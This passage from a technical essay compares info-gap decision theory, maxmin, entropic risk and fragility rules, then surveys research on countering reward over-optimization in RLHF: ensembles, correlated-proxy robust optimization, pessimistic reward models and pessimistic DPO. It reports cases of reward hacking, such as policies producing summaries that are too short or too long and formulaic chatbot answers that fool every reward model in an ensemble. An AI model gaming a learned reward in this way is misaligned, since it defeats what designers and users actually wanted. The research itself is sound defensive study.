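| F | Between 51 and 52 | 1 | 99% |
| G | Below 45 or above 55 | 5 | 10% |

A robust satisficer chooses G. If the number could be anything up to 1,000, F would succeed in 99.9% of the range and G in 1%, but F's robustness would still be 1 and G's would still be 5. Sniedovich proves that, in general, once the range extends a little beyond the first failure, making it larger has no effect on robustness. He calls the part of the range that the calculation never reaches "No Man's Land".

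The shares in the table give every part of the range equal weight, which is debatable. But G does better than F only if the number is between 51 and 52, while F does better whenever it is below 45 or above 55. Someone who thinks G is more likely to succeed must think the number is more likely to fall between 51 and 52 than outside 45 to 55, which is hard to believe if 50 was a wild guess.

Policies A, B and C do not have this problem. With a threshold of 3, B fails if its true reward is more than 1.33 error scales below the estimate and succeeds otherwise, so its robustness marks the only boundary between success and failure. The objection matters most when a policy can fail at one level of error and succeed at a larger one. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* quotes the philosopher Jan Sprenger, who gives climate science as a field where this may happen, because non-linear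 dynamics can make the regions of acceptable results "ill-behaved". In the Sussex water study, some plans failed in a mild future and succeeded in a harsher one.

For a learned reward, the answer depends on what the designers are unsure about. A policy's expected reward is a weighted average of the rewards of its responses, so if only those rewards are uncertain, a larger error in the same direction cannot turn a failure back into a success. If the designers are also unsure how people or other systems will react to the policy, it may fail in small regions close to the estimate and succeed in large regions beyond them.

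### The radius of stability

Engineers and mathematicians have used the same measure since about 1960 under the name "radius of stability". It is the largest disturbance, in the worst direction, that a system can take without becoming unstable. Suppose a machine runs at 200 degrees and works properly between 170 and 215. Its radius of stability is 15 degrees, the distance to the nearer limit. If it also worked between 230 and 400 degrees, the radius would still be 15.

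In *Debunking Info-Gap decision theory*, Sniedovich proves in one step that info-gap robustness is a radius of stability. If an option counts as "stable" wherever its reward reaches the threshold, then its info-gap robustness is the size of the largest set around the estimate in which it is stable everywhere.

The radius of stability makes sense for the machine because its operator knows that the setting is 200 degrees and worries about small departures from it. In the bandit problem that Saday and colleagues studied, the agent likewise knows which action it picked before the adversary shifted it. Sniedovich does not object to such uses, and *Fooled by local robustness* (Sniedovich, 2012) calls these measures "utterly unsuitable" only for severe uncertainty.

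Sniedovich takes the meaning of "severe" from Ben-Haim's books. According to his commentary *The CSIRO Report (Keith Hayes, 2011)*, the books describe an uncertainty in which the range of possible values may be vast, the estimate may be no better than a guess, and nobody has grounds to consider values near the estimate more likely than values far away. The last condition is the most serious problem for info-gap, because if values near the estimate are no more likely than others, it is unclear why failures there should decide the choice.

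### Ben-Haim's reply

Ben-Haim answers that info-gap isn't a local analysis, because the nested sets usually grow without limit. They stop only at a physical or logical boundary, such as a probability of 1 or a mass of zero. The analyst never assumes a true horizon of uncertainty. Ben-Haim accepts that a different best guess would usually lead to a different decision, but says that the analyst doesn't assume the guess is correct and does the calculation to find out how wrong it can be.

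This shows that info-gap doesn't require the true value to be close to the estimate, but not that the calculation uses information from far away. The sets around 50 can grow without limit, but values more than 1 away don't affect F's robustness, and values more than 5 away don't affect G's. Considering the whole robustness curve helps somewhat, since a lower threshold usually makes the calculation take in values further from the estimate. However, the curve records only the worst result within each distance, which can never improve as the sets grow, so F's failure at 51 counts against it at every greater distance.

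Ben-Haim's proxy theorems offer a better defence, because they can hold even if all the estimates are far too high. If the true rewards of A, B and C are each 1.2 error scales below their estimates, they are 2.8, 3.4 and 2.4. Only B, the most robust policy at a threshold of 3, reaches that threshold. Sniedovich argues in *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* that the theory turns a rumour into a robust decision, against the maxim "garbage in, garbage out". This criticism is too strong, because a ranking can still be right when the estimates are poor if they are all poor in the same way, though with a learned reward they probably aren't.

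### The review by Hayes and colleagues

Sniedovich's tone has made it easy for defenders to treat the dispute as one man's campaign, and he repeatedly calls info-gap "voodoo decision theory". The most useful independent assessment comes from ecologists and statisticians. Keith Hayes of CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, had written an info-gap paper with Ben-Haim and others in 2007. Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013), in *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory*, reviewed the method's use in ecology and listed four concerns:

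- The results are sensitive to the initial estimates.
- The analysis is local.
- Analysts choose the error model arbitrarily.
- They bring in ideas of plausibility ad hoc.

Hayes described the problem with estimates in a 2011 report, which *The CSIRO Report (Keith Hayes, 2011)* quotes at length. Two equally credible experts may give different estimates, and info-gap has no likelihoods for weighing one against the other. Suppose one expert puts policy B's reward at 7 and another puts it at 6.3. The difference is less than a quarter of B's error scale, but the lower estimate reduces B's robustness at a threshold of 3 from 1.33 to 1.10. That is below C's robustness of 1.13, so C becomes the choice.

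An analyst can repeat the calculation with several estimates, but Sniedovich points out that this may produce several "best" options with no way to choose among them. A cautious analyst might score each policy by the lowest robustness that either expert's estimate implies. In this example, this rule selects C, the extreme policy.

Hayes's report is fairer to info-gap on this point than Sniedovich is. It says that other methods of analysing uncertainty are also sensitive to estimates, and that info-gap's greatest strength is to put uncertainty at the forefront of the decision. If the ranking of two options reverses at low robustness, the analyst learns that current knowledge is too poor for a reliable choice. This is a good use of the method, but the analyst still doesn't know which option to pick while gathering more information.

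The choice of error model can reverse a ranking even when everyone agrees on the estimates. Suppose planners can release an endangered animal at one of two sites. At the first, they expect predators to kill 2% of the animals each year, and the population will die out if the rate exceeds 5%. At the second, where the animals breed faster, the expected rate is 10% and the limit is 15%. If errors are proportional, the first site is more robust, because its rate can rise by 150% before reaching the limit and the second's by only 50%. If errors are in percentage points, the second is more robust, because its rate can rise by 5 points and the first's by only 3. Sprenger makes the same complaint about measuring errors as fractions, and adds that the info-gap literature often doesn't discuss such decisions.

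Analysts who know how far predation rates have varied at similar sites can build that variation into the error model. Without such information, they still have to choose a model, and their choice can determine the recommendation.

Once the calculation is finished, a planner who learns that B can tolerate errors of up to 1.33 scales will naturally ask whether larger errors are likely, and info-gap provides no way to tell. Hayes wrote in 2011 that analysts who chose the method to avoid specifying probabilities "may be disappointed" to find that they need to judge plausibility after all. Hayes and colleagues were harsher in their 2013 review, calling appeals to plausibility "incompatible with the theory's core premise" in passages that Sniedovich quotes.

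The question "how robust is robust enough?", which Ben-Haim treats as a value judgement, is partly a question of fact. The answer depends on how common errors larger than 1.33 scales are, as well as on how much safety the planner wants. Analysts would do better to say at the start how common they think such errors are. They could assume, for instance, that values close to the estimate are at least as likely as values further away. This would give them a reason to start from the estimate, though not always to choose the more robust option. If likelihood fell only very slowly with distance from 50, F would still be more likely to succeed than G.

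### Wrong numbers and wrong models

Hayes and colleagues also found that ecologists had used info-gap almost exclusively for uncertainty about the values of a model's parameters. The ecologists had mostly ignored uncertainty about the structure of the model's equations and about dependence between parameters. Hayes and colleagues call this paradoxical, because the neglected sources of uncertainty can be just as severe.

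Mogensen and Thorstad describe a classification by Warren Walker and colleagues that helps explain the gap. It distinguishes four kinds of uncertainty about a model: what it should include, which equations it should use, what values its parameters have, and what data go into it. People can be confident about some of these and not others. For example, an analyst may know every input precisely and still have the wrong equations.

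The rhino study shows how much a parameter analysis can leave out. Regan and colleagues offered five explanations for the poor results of the 1987 analysis, but their info-gap analysis dealt with only one, incorrect probabilities and utilities. Captive breeding could have been robust to errors in every number in the table and still have failed because of a threat the table omitted.

Ignoring dependence between errors can make a good option look fragile. Suppose a reserve has a wet site and a dry site, each expected to support 50 animals. A wet year adds 20 animals at one and removes 20 at the other, and a dry year does the opposite, so the total is always 100. An error model that lets both sites lose 20 animals at once gives a worst total of 60. A planner comparing worst cases under that model would choose a single site that reliably supports 70, although the pair always supports 100.

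This is mainly a criticism of how ecologists have used info-gap. Ben-Haim notes that the uncertain quantity can be a function or a set of functions, so an analyst could let the equations vary as well as the numbers. But the analyst would then have to define a distance between equations, which is harder to justify than a percentage error in a death rate.

Learned rewards have structural errors too, such as the one that kept the *Montezuma's Revenge* agent at the top of its ladder. If all the reward models in an ensemble make the same mistaken assumption about people's choices, they could agree closely on the wrong answer, and error scales based on their disagreement would then be small.

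### Does info-gap fill a practical gap?

Mark Burgman and Helen Regan, who worked on the rhino study, replied to Sniedovich's 2012 article in *Ecological Applications*. In their letter, which Technion lists as *Information-gap decision theory fills a gap in ecological applications*, they defended the method as useful to ecologists and dismissed part of the criticism as "haggling over terminology".

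Burgman had made the practical case in more detail in a 2008 newsletter article, which Sniedovich answers point by point. A manager eventually has to buy the land or build the fence and, whatever method led to that choice, will want to know how wrong the model could be before the result became unacceptable. Burgman also observed that no method can guarantee that the true value lies within the safe area around the estimate.

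Sniedovich replies that ecologists use info-gap to make decisions as well as to check decisions already made, and that they say they chose it because the uncertainty is severe. He cites a 2006 paper on nature reserves, co-written by Burgman, that recommended info-gap as "a standard practice in computational reserve planning" and said that under severe uncertainty "we do not have a meaningful estimate of the error". He adds that choosing first doesn't remove the problem, because the manager still learns nothing about how the chosen option performs beyond its first failure.

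Sniedovich (2014), in *Response to Burgman and Regan*, denies that there was any gap to fill. Maxmin dates from around 1940 and the radius of stability from around 1960, both decades before Ben-Haim's books.

The two sides mean different things by a gap. Sniedovich is right that mathematicians already had the tools, but those tools did not help ecologists, who never used them. Info-gap gave ecologists a standard way to ask how much error a plan could tolerate. The letter's defence is strong when info-gap is compared with trusting a single best estimate. It is much weaker when the comparison is with Robust Decision Making, which simulates each plan over the whole range of possibilities and so would show that F succeeds almost everywhere. Info-gap's popularity among ecologists also does not show that it suits severe uncertainty. Hayes and colleagues advise managers not to adopt it as a default.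 They place the burden on users to explain why it should give useful answers to their particular problem, which seems right.

### Do maxmin and entropic risk share the weakness?

The next table scores options F and G under each rule. Depending on the rule, the score is robustness, worst reward, risk-adjusted value or fragility. Higher scores are better, except for fragility.

| Rule | F | G | Choice |
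|---|---|---|---|
| Info-gap, threshold 5 | 1 | 5 | G |
| Maxmin, errors up to 3 | 0 | 10 | G |
| Maxmin, the whole range | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| Entropic risk, β = 5, all values equally likely | 9.7 | 0.5 | F |
| Entropic risk, β = 5, normal belief around 50 with standard deviation 1 | 6.9 | 10.0 | G |
| Fragility, threshold 5 | 5 | 1 | G |

A maxmin agent never prefers F, whatever horizon its designers choose. Neither option fails if the horizon is below 1, only F fails if it is between 1 and 5, and both fail if it is above 5. Considering the whole range removes the dependence on the estimate, but it does not reveal F's advantage, because a maxmin agent ignores how many possibilities lead to failure.

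Smaller uncertainty sets are usually centred on an estimate too, and Kurtz and van Parys explain why their size is hard to choose when the estimate comes from modern machine learning. They call a prediction "wild" if it is usually accurate but very large errors can't be ruled out. A set large enough to be safe then gives a guarantee too weak to be useful, but a smaller set may exclude the truth.

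Their example is a company choosing where to put a hub to serve customers whose frustration grows with the square of their distance from it. In a simplified version, the company predicts that everyone lives at one point on a straight road, and the prediction may be wrong by 2 km on average. If customers could live up to 100 km away in either direction, 2% of them might live that far away, for an average frustration of 200. If they could live up to 1,000 km away, 0.2% might live that far away, for an average of 2,000. The worst case is ten times as bad although the average error is the same. Maxmin's guarantee thus depends on the size of the whole range, unlike info-gap robustness, but this can make the guarantee worthless. In the full version, the best site moves away from the predicted average location as the set of customer distributions under consideration grows. Once the set contains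 every possible distribution, the company chooses the centre of the whole region, whatever it predicted.

Entropic risk is the only rule in the table that can favour F, because it accounts for how probable each failure is. It can also be as local as info-gap. An agent with a narrow belief around 50 gives F a 14% chance of failing and G almost none. Designers must state that belief openly, so they cannot bring plausibility in afterwards. But someone who has no idea which values are likely has no more reason to choose a narrow belief than a wide one.

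All three rules are also sensitive to the estimates. The earlier agents with a threshold of 3, a horizon of 1.2 and a β of 5 all chose B. If B's estimate falls from 7 to 6.3, the satisficer and the entropic-risk agent switch to C, and the maxmin agent switches to A. A structural error in the model can also mislead all three if their sets or beliefs don't allow for it.

### Does fragility answer the objection?

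Fragility, unlike info-gap robustness, limits the shortfall at every distance, so large failures in No Man's Land can change the choice. If G earned −95 instead of 0 whenever the number was below 45 or above 55, its info-gap robustness would still be 5, and a robust satisficer would still choose it. But its fragility would rise from 1 to 20, because it could fall 100 points short of the threshold at a distance of 5. F's fragility is 5, so an agent that minimizes fragility would switch to F.

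In the original example, however, the fragility rule still chooses G. Fragility divides each shortfall by its distance from the estimate, so F's failure at a distance of 1 counts five times as much as an equal failure at a distance of 5. The number of values at which an option fails makes no difference.

The fragility rule is less sensitive than info-gap to small changes in an estimate, except near the threshold, where a small change can make an option's fragility infinite. At a threshold of 3, with no upper limit on errors, the rule still chooses A if B's estimate is lowered to 6.3. But if A's estimate fell from 4 to 2.9, its fragility would jump from 1 to infinity and the agent would choose B. The version that Saday and colleagues developed for uncertain probabilities has the same jump. If the estimate in the F and G example were 51.5 instead of 50, F would have infinite fragility despite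 succeeding in 99% of the range.

Better data can make the centre more trustworthy. The held-out cases that Zhao and colleagues use show how large a prediction's errors tend to be, without any assumption about the shape of their distribution. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) reports that satisficing generally did better than maxmin on well-known data sets when researchers tuned the satisficing target and the maxmin set size on held-out data. These are good reasons to use fragility where such data exist, but they provide little evidence about severe uncertainty, because an estimate tested on held-out cases is no longer a wild guess.

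Kurtz and van Parys propose a method that needs neither a threshold nor a single horizon. For every error size, it measures the gap between an option's worst result and the best worst result that any option guarantees at that size. In its simplest form, it selects the option whose largest gap is smallest. For errors from 0 to 2, the largest gap is 8 for A, 5 for B and 6 for C, so it selects B. The method covers every error size but still measures errors from the prediction. The largest gap is 10 for F and 0 for G, so it selects G.

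## What has pessimism achieved against learned rewards?

Researchers can test pessimism on learned rewards more directly than ecologists could test info-gap on rhinos, because a large gold model can stand in for the true reward. Coste, Anwar and colleagues used this method, borrowed from Gao and colleagues, to test whether a pessimistic agent avoids over-optimization (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023).

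### The first ensemble experiments

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random starting values and the order of the data. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion, and most of the reward models 44 million. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to approximate the rate at which human raters disagree. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the minimum, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

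In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples per prompt, policies chosen by an ensemble ended about 30% higher on the gold score than those chosen by a single reward model, and about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. The two pessimistic rules showed no over-optimization, but the plain average over-optimized on the noisy labels.

Over-optimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Pessimism alone reduced it, but removing it also required a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, which barely lowered the gold score. In the same experiment, a single reward model without pessimism needed a coefficient of 0.2, twenty times larger, and the policy did much worse as a result.

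Training and running five reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this by having three output layers share one network, which reached about the same gold score as three separate models.

The flipped labels in these experiments were random, and ensembles cancel random errors well. Human judgements also contain errors that every reward model in the ensemble may learn. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used comparisons from real people and found less encouraging results.

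### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

A reward model usually starts as a language model pretrained on a large body of text, which designers then fine-tune on comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five models from scratch and fine-tuned each five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

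The reward models disagreed much more after a policy had been optimized against one of them. When two models with different pretraining each scored the same 16 responses, their top choices differed more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining as the one used to select a response also tended to overrate that response, while models with different pretraining gave it clearly lower scores. Ensembles with varied pretraining therefore worked better than ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning, and both worked better than a single model.

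Neither kind of ensemble stopped reward hacking. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and the chatbots overused formulaic answer formats. All the members of the ensemble gave these outputs high rewards.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the minimum worked worse than the other ways of combining scores. They also point out that the minimum can ignore a model entirely, because comparisons fix only differences in reward, so each model may add its own constant to every score for a prompt. If one model scores two responses 5 and 4 and another scores them 0 and 1, the second supplies the minimum for both. They avoided this by adding a small training penalty that pulled the scores for each pair towards a sum of zero.

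*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that enlarging an ensemble does not correct a bias its members share. The policy converges on the one that is best for the biased reward, whereas with unbiased members it approaches the one that is best for the true reward.

A small calculation shows why this matters for a pessimist. Suppose each member's error has standard deviation σ, and a share ρ of the variance comes from an error common to all of them. Then, on average,

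- the error variance of the mean of k members is σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k), which never falls below ρσ², and
- the variance among the members is σ² × (1 − ρ), because a common error causes no disagreement.

Pessimism based on disagreement protects only against errors that the ensemble members make separately. Policy C has an error scale of 8, but if the members share 90% of the error variance, the scale estimated from their disagreement is only 2.5. If the scales for A and B were right, a satisficer with a threshold of 3, a maxmin agent with a horizon of 1.2 and an entropic-risk agent with a β of 5 would all switch from B to C.

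### Guarding against every correlated reward

Another approach is to start from the reward function and consider what else the true reward could be. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking assumes that a stand-in reward correlates with the true one in the situations a reference policy encounters. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) use that assumption to define an uncertainty set of every reward function whose correlation with the stand-in, measured under the reference policy, equals a given number r. Their agent is a maxmin agent over this set.

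Let P be the stand-in reward, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The rewards in the set have the same mean and standard deviation. Liu and colleagues find the worst of them with Lagrange multipliers, but a shorter argument gives the same answer.

1. Let w be the ratio between how often the new policy takes an action in some situation and how often the reference policy does. The new policy's average reward equals the average of w × R under the reference policy.
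2. Every reward in the set has the form R = rP + √(1 − r²) × W, where W averages 0, has a standard deviation of 1 and is uncorrelated with P. The adversary can choose only W.
3. The average of (w − 1)² under the reference policy is the chi-squared divergence, χ². It measures how far the new policy has moved. Part of that movement follows P, and its size is p, the new policy's average stand-in reward. The rest has size √(χ² − p²), and the adversary does the most damage by pointing W directly against it.

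The policy's worst-case reward is therefore

r × p − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²)

Suppose the reference policy gives responses that score +1 half the time and −1 half the time, and r is 0.7. One new policy gives only the +1 responses, in their original proportions. It has p = 1 and χ² = 1, so its worst case is a gain of 0.7. A second policy always gives a single +1 response that used to appear 1% of the time. It earns the same stand-in reward, but its χ² is 99 and its worst case is −6.4. The worst cases differ because the adversary can make one rare response terrible without changing the correlation much, but can't do the same to half of the reference policy's responses.

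Laidlaw and colleagues had already proposed a similar penalty in occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), which in the same units maximizes p − √(1 − r²) × √χ². The two penalties differ mainly when the stand-in is weak. Relative to the stand-in reward, Liu and colleagues' penalty has 3.3 times the weight of ORPO's at a correlation of 0.3, but only 1.1 times at 0.9. It also leaves out the part of the movement that follows P.

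Liu and colleagues prove that if the true reward belongs to the set, a policy's true gain over the reference policy is at least its worst-case value. A positive worst-case value would therefore rule out reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it.

### Where the reference policy never goes

The proof requires that the new policy take only actions that the reference policy sometimes takes. A correlation measured under the reference policy contains no information about other actions, so the adversary can make their rewards arbitrarily low. Because w divides by how often the reference policy takes an action, χ² is infinite if the new policy takes an action that the reference policy never takes.

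An infinite penalty should keep the agent from going where the reference policy never goes, but the agent works with an estimate of w. Both methods train a network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's, then calculate w from its output. Liu and colleagues found that the original ORPO code gave this network too few updates, so it underestimated w and the policy still went where the reference policy never does. In their traffic simulation, an ORPO policy spent about 0.04% of its time there. Training the network for longer halved that share, and the network detected no such time for their own agent. In two other environments it detected none for any policy, but they suspect that it missed rare events.

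The formula never strictly breaks down for language models, because they give every possible string some tiny probability, but it becomes very severe. If a policy always gives a response that the reference policy gives once in a million tries, √χ² is about 1,000.

### Results in five environments

Liu and colleagues compared their agent with ORPO on five tasks. The traffic task again uses speed as a stand-in for short commutes. In the pandemic task, the stand-in reward leaves out political cost. In the insulin task, the stand-in is the expected cost to the patient, while the true reward is based on blood glucose. In the gardening task, the agent can collect a bonus at a sprinkler without watering tomatoes. In the chatbot task, a 70-million-parameter model provides the stand-in reward and an 8-billion-parameter model provides the true reward.

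The table gives gains over the reference policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy.

| Task | True gain, ORPO | True gain, maxmin | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Chatbot | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

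The maxmin agent has the better worst case in every row, but it was trained for that, so the result mostly confirms that the training had an effect. On the true reward, it beat ORPO in two tasks and lost in three, where it achieved between 65% and 75% of ORPO's gain. The true-reward comparison somewhat favors ORPO, because Liu and colleagues tuned ORPO on the true reward, which real designers cannot see, and tuned their own agent on its worst case. In the pandemic task, ORPO did worse than the reference policy, a plain case of reward hacking, although it did better than the reference policy with two of the other penalty settings they tried.

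By construction, every reward in the set averages zero under the reference policy, so that policy's worst case is exactly 0. Every trained policy in the table has a worst case below 0, so the maxmin agent would have scored higher on its own objective by keeping the reference policy. A guarantee that the true gain is at least −268 standard deviations is not useful. The real gains in the third column are evidence that the method can work when well tuned, but the theorem does not explain them.

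In the tomato task, an ORPO policy with the longer network training had a better worst case than the maxmin agent (−1.09 against −1.37) when unvisited situations are excluded. The maxmin agent spent less time in those situations, but including them gives it the better worst case only if the reward there could fall below about −13,500.

Liu and colleagues also ran an ensemble on the chatbot task. It improved on the reference policy by 0.15 points of true reward, compared with 0.35 for the maxmin agent and 0.54 for ORPO.

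A second version of their agent did obtain positive guarantees, by considering only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. In traffic it kept 97% of ORPO's true gain and had a worst case of +0.20 over rewards of this form. In the pandemic it had the highest true gain of any method, 3.65, and a worst case of +0.65. When Liu and colleagues recalculated the worst cases with the true reward's features, including ones the agent had not seen in training, the results fell to −0.12 in traffic and −0.17 in the pandemic. The weights in the worst-case reward also show designers which feature an adversary would exploit.

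### Choosing the correlation

All of this depends on r, which nobody knows. Liu and colleagues trained their maxmin agent at nine values of r in four of the tasks. Some of the resulting true rewards, in the original units, were:

| Assumed correlation | Traffic | Tomatoes | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1,428 | 0.1 | −18.5 | −169 |
| 0.4 | −733 | 8.2 | −19.2 | −114 |
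| 0.7 | −1,399 | 0.2 | −11.0 | −52 |
| 0.9 | −1,337 | 0.4 | −11.1 | −48 |
| *Reference policy* | −1,004 | 6.0 | −12.0 | −80 |

No single value beat the reference policy in all four tasks. The maxmin agent beat the reference policy in 13 of 36 runs. ORPO beat it 15 times at the corresponding settings, a range that Liu and colleagues consider too narrow for ORPO.

The top row shows the strangest result. An agent that assumes a correlation of 0.1 is extremely pessimistic and should stay close to the reference policy, yet it did much worse than that policy. A perfectly trained maxmin agent could always match the reference policy, so these failures probably come from the training and not from the decision rule, though the distinction may not matter much to a designer.

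Liu and colleagues suggest estimating r from a sample of behaviour for which people supply the true reward. With 100 such labels and a measured correlation of 0.4, the standard 95% interval is 0.22 to 0.55. In the traffic task, the agent did well at r = 0.4 but worse than the reference policy at r = 0.5, and both values fall within that interval. Narrowing it to between 0.35 and 0.45 would take about 1,100 labels. Liu and colleagues also propose, but have not tried, training an agent to minimize its largest regret over all values of r, much as Kurtz and van Parys do over error sizes.

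### Making the reward model itself pessimistic

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PET, a three-step method that builds pessimism into the reward model before any policy trains on it.

1. Fit a reward model to the comparisons in the usual way.
2. Fine-tune it to lower the scores of its own favourites. For each prompt, take the response it rates highest out of 64, and reduce the gap between that score and the score of the reference policy's response. A second term penalizes the model if it stops predicting the human comparisons.
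3. Train a policy on the result.

The second term determines which scores can fall. If many comparisons show that a kind of response is good, lowering its score makes the predictions worse. An overrated response with few comparisons behind it can be scored lower with little effect on the predictions. In the running example, C's reward would fall a long way and A's hardly at all.

Xu and colleagues tested the method with 1-billion-parameter models that summarize Reddit posts. They used a larger language model to measure how often the summaries beat ones written by people.

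| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without | KL divergence with penalty | KL divergence without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% | 9.2 | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% | 11.6 | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to a collapse, but the pessimistic one did not. The policy trained with the pessimistic model was still good despite having moved very far from the reference policy, which is difficult to reconcile with the idea that distance makes a policy dangerous. Xu and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty is unnecessary when the reward model is pessimistic, and that the penalty rules out good policies.

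The first half of that conclusion fits the data. But 40.8% is barely above the 40.2% that the ordinary method reached, so on this task pessimism replaced the penalty without improving on it. The gain was clearer on a second task, writing positive film reviews, where PET scored 98.3, against 91.8 for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The model that labelled the training data for that task also judged the results, so it defined the true reward. Both tests used small models and a fixed set of comparisons.

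Designers who drop the KL penalty need something in its place. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, replaced it with an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over many responses. Liu and colleagues cite a proof that this makes an agent robust to some errors in its reward. The bonus did not help on the same summarization task. The 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimized at every setting and never beat its starting point, while an ordinary KL penalty kept it stable at a learning rate ten times as high. Models of 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters trained stably at a low learning rate, but the smaller one did about as well at that rate without the bonus. Each result comes from a single run. Still, robustness to some errors is evidently not enough if reward hacking exploits different ones.

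### Pessimism without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model. It trains the policy to make preferred responses more probable, relative to the reference policy, than rejected ones, and the logarithm of that relative probability acts as a learned reward. DPO also over-optimizes. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies a worst-case rule to DPO.

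Their method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into separate parts and trains one policy on each. To answer a prompt, it takes the lowest probability that any policy gives each response, then rescales these minimums to sum to 100%. For example, ignoring a correction for each policy's overall scale, suppose one policy gives three responses probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and another gives them 10%, 50% and 40%. The minimums are 10%, 30% and 10%, so PEPO gives the responses 20%, 60% and 20% of the time. The second response becomes the most likely because both policies give it a reasonable probability, even though the first policy gives the first response a higher one.

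Nobody can list every possible response, so PEPO draws one from a single policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by that policy's probability for the response. In the example, it accepts half of its draws. It needs more draws when the policies disagree more. Barla and colleagues suggest that a model could answer "I do not know" after too many draws.

They prove that PEPO can compete with any policy that the data cover well, where the measure of coverage is

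C* = the sum over responses of π*(y)² / π_data(y)

averaged over prompts. Here π* is the policy to compete with and π_data is whatever produced the responses in the data. This is the chi-squared divergence again, plus one. Ordinary DPO needs the data to cover every policy it might learn, including bad ones. Earlier pessimistic versions of DPO have similar guarantees but need to know π_data, which designers often don't, because many data sets contain responses from other companies' models.

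The proof applies to a finite table of prompts and responses. For 1,000 prompts, 1,000 responses and 95% confidence, it requires more than 80 policies. In the experiments, two or three were enough. For two of the base models, adding more made the results worse because each policy then had less data.

In tests on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped, as usual, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. At each method's best point, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons with a Llama model and 87.2% with a Mistral model. The best earlier pessimistic method, which uses a chi-squared penalty, won 70.7% and 82.8%. Most of these tests used an approximation that takes the minimum one token at a time. Splitting the data doesn't correct errors that all the parts contain, and since the policies all start from the same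 model, Eisenstein and colleagues' finding about shared pretraining presumably applies to them too.

### Entropic risk and lower quantiles

Hahami and colleagues showed that the three rules in the ensemble experiments are special cases of entropic risk. They did not train a policy with the exact formula, so its advantage when a minority of reward models give a response a low score has been calculated but not tested. They take the success of the variance rule as a sign that real ensembles have fairly symmetrical errors. That inference is weak, because an ensemble whose members all miss a flaw will also look symmetrical.

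Coste and colleagues' settings suggest that choosing β and the KL coefficient separately is safer than setting them equal, as Hahami and colleagues do for simplicity. For best-of-n sampling, the variance rule worked best with a λ of 0.5, which corresponds to a β of 1. In reinforcement learning, the best KL coefficient was 0.01. Setting β to 0.01 as well would give a λ of 50.

Hahami and colleagues also describe a 2024 method by Dorka that learns a distribution of rewards for each response and optimizes its lower quantiles. This is close to value at risk, so it accounts for skewed beliefs without assuming a normal distribution. Comparing it directly with the exact entropic formula, on responses where the reward models split eight to two, would be a good test of both.

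### The cost of too much pessimism

A pessimistic agent marks down responses that the designers know little about, which can include good ones. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, adding a KL penalty to an already pessimistic reward lowered the win rate from 40.8% to 36.0%. The two safeguards partly duplicate each other, but each still restricts the policy.

Part of this problem comes from measuring unfamiliarity badly. KL divergence depends on the probability of the exact words, so an ordinary answer in unusual wording can look as strange as a hacked one. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) instead measures distance inside the reward model. It trains the reward model to discard whatever does not help predict human preferences, then penalizes responses whose internal representations lie far from those of the reference policy's responses.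 Across four language models and 15 data sets, hacked responses were outliers by this measure, while normal ones were not. However, GPT-4 labeled the responses as hacked or normal, so any hacking it missed would have been labeled normal. The method might also penalize an excellent answer of a kind the reference policy never gives.

No penalty can separate unfamiliar good responses from unfamiliar bad ones without more information than a fixed data set contains. Collecting new comparisons during training can provide that information, though Xu and colleagues note that it costs more. The disagreements that make an agent pessimistic can also be used to choose which comparisons to collect. For example, a maxmin agent with a horizon of 1.2 rejects policy C because C's worst reward is 2.4, compared with 3.4 for B. If the error scale shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, 25%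 more comparisons about C would be enough to make the agent choose it, provided C's estimated reward stayed at 12. The estimate would probably fall because of the optimizer's curse, and if it fell far enough, the agent would have been right to reject C.

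## Can an agent satisfice on a learned reward?

Suppose designers tell a chatbot to give only responses that score at least 5 on its learned reward. One reward model scores two responses to a prompt at 6 and 5, and another scores them at 1 and 0. Both gaps are 1, so under the Bradley–Terry formula both models predict that people will prefer the first response 73% of the time. No comparison between the two responses could show which model is right, even though both responses pass under the first model and neither passes under the second.

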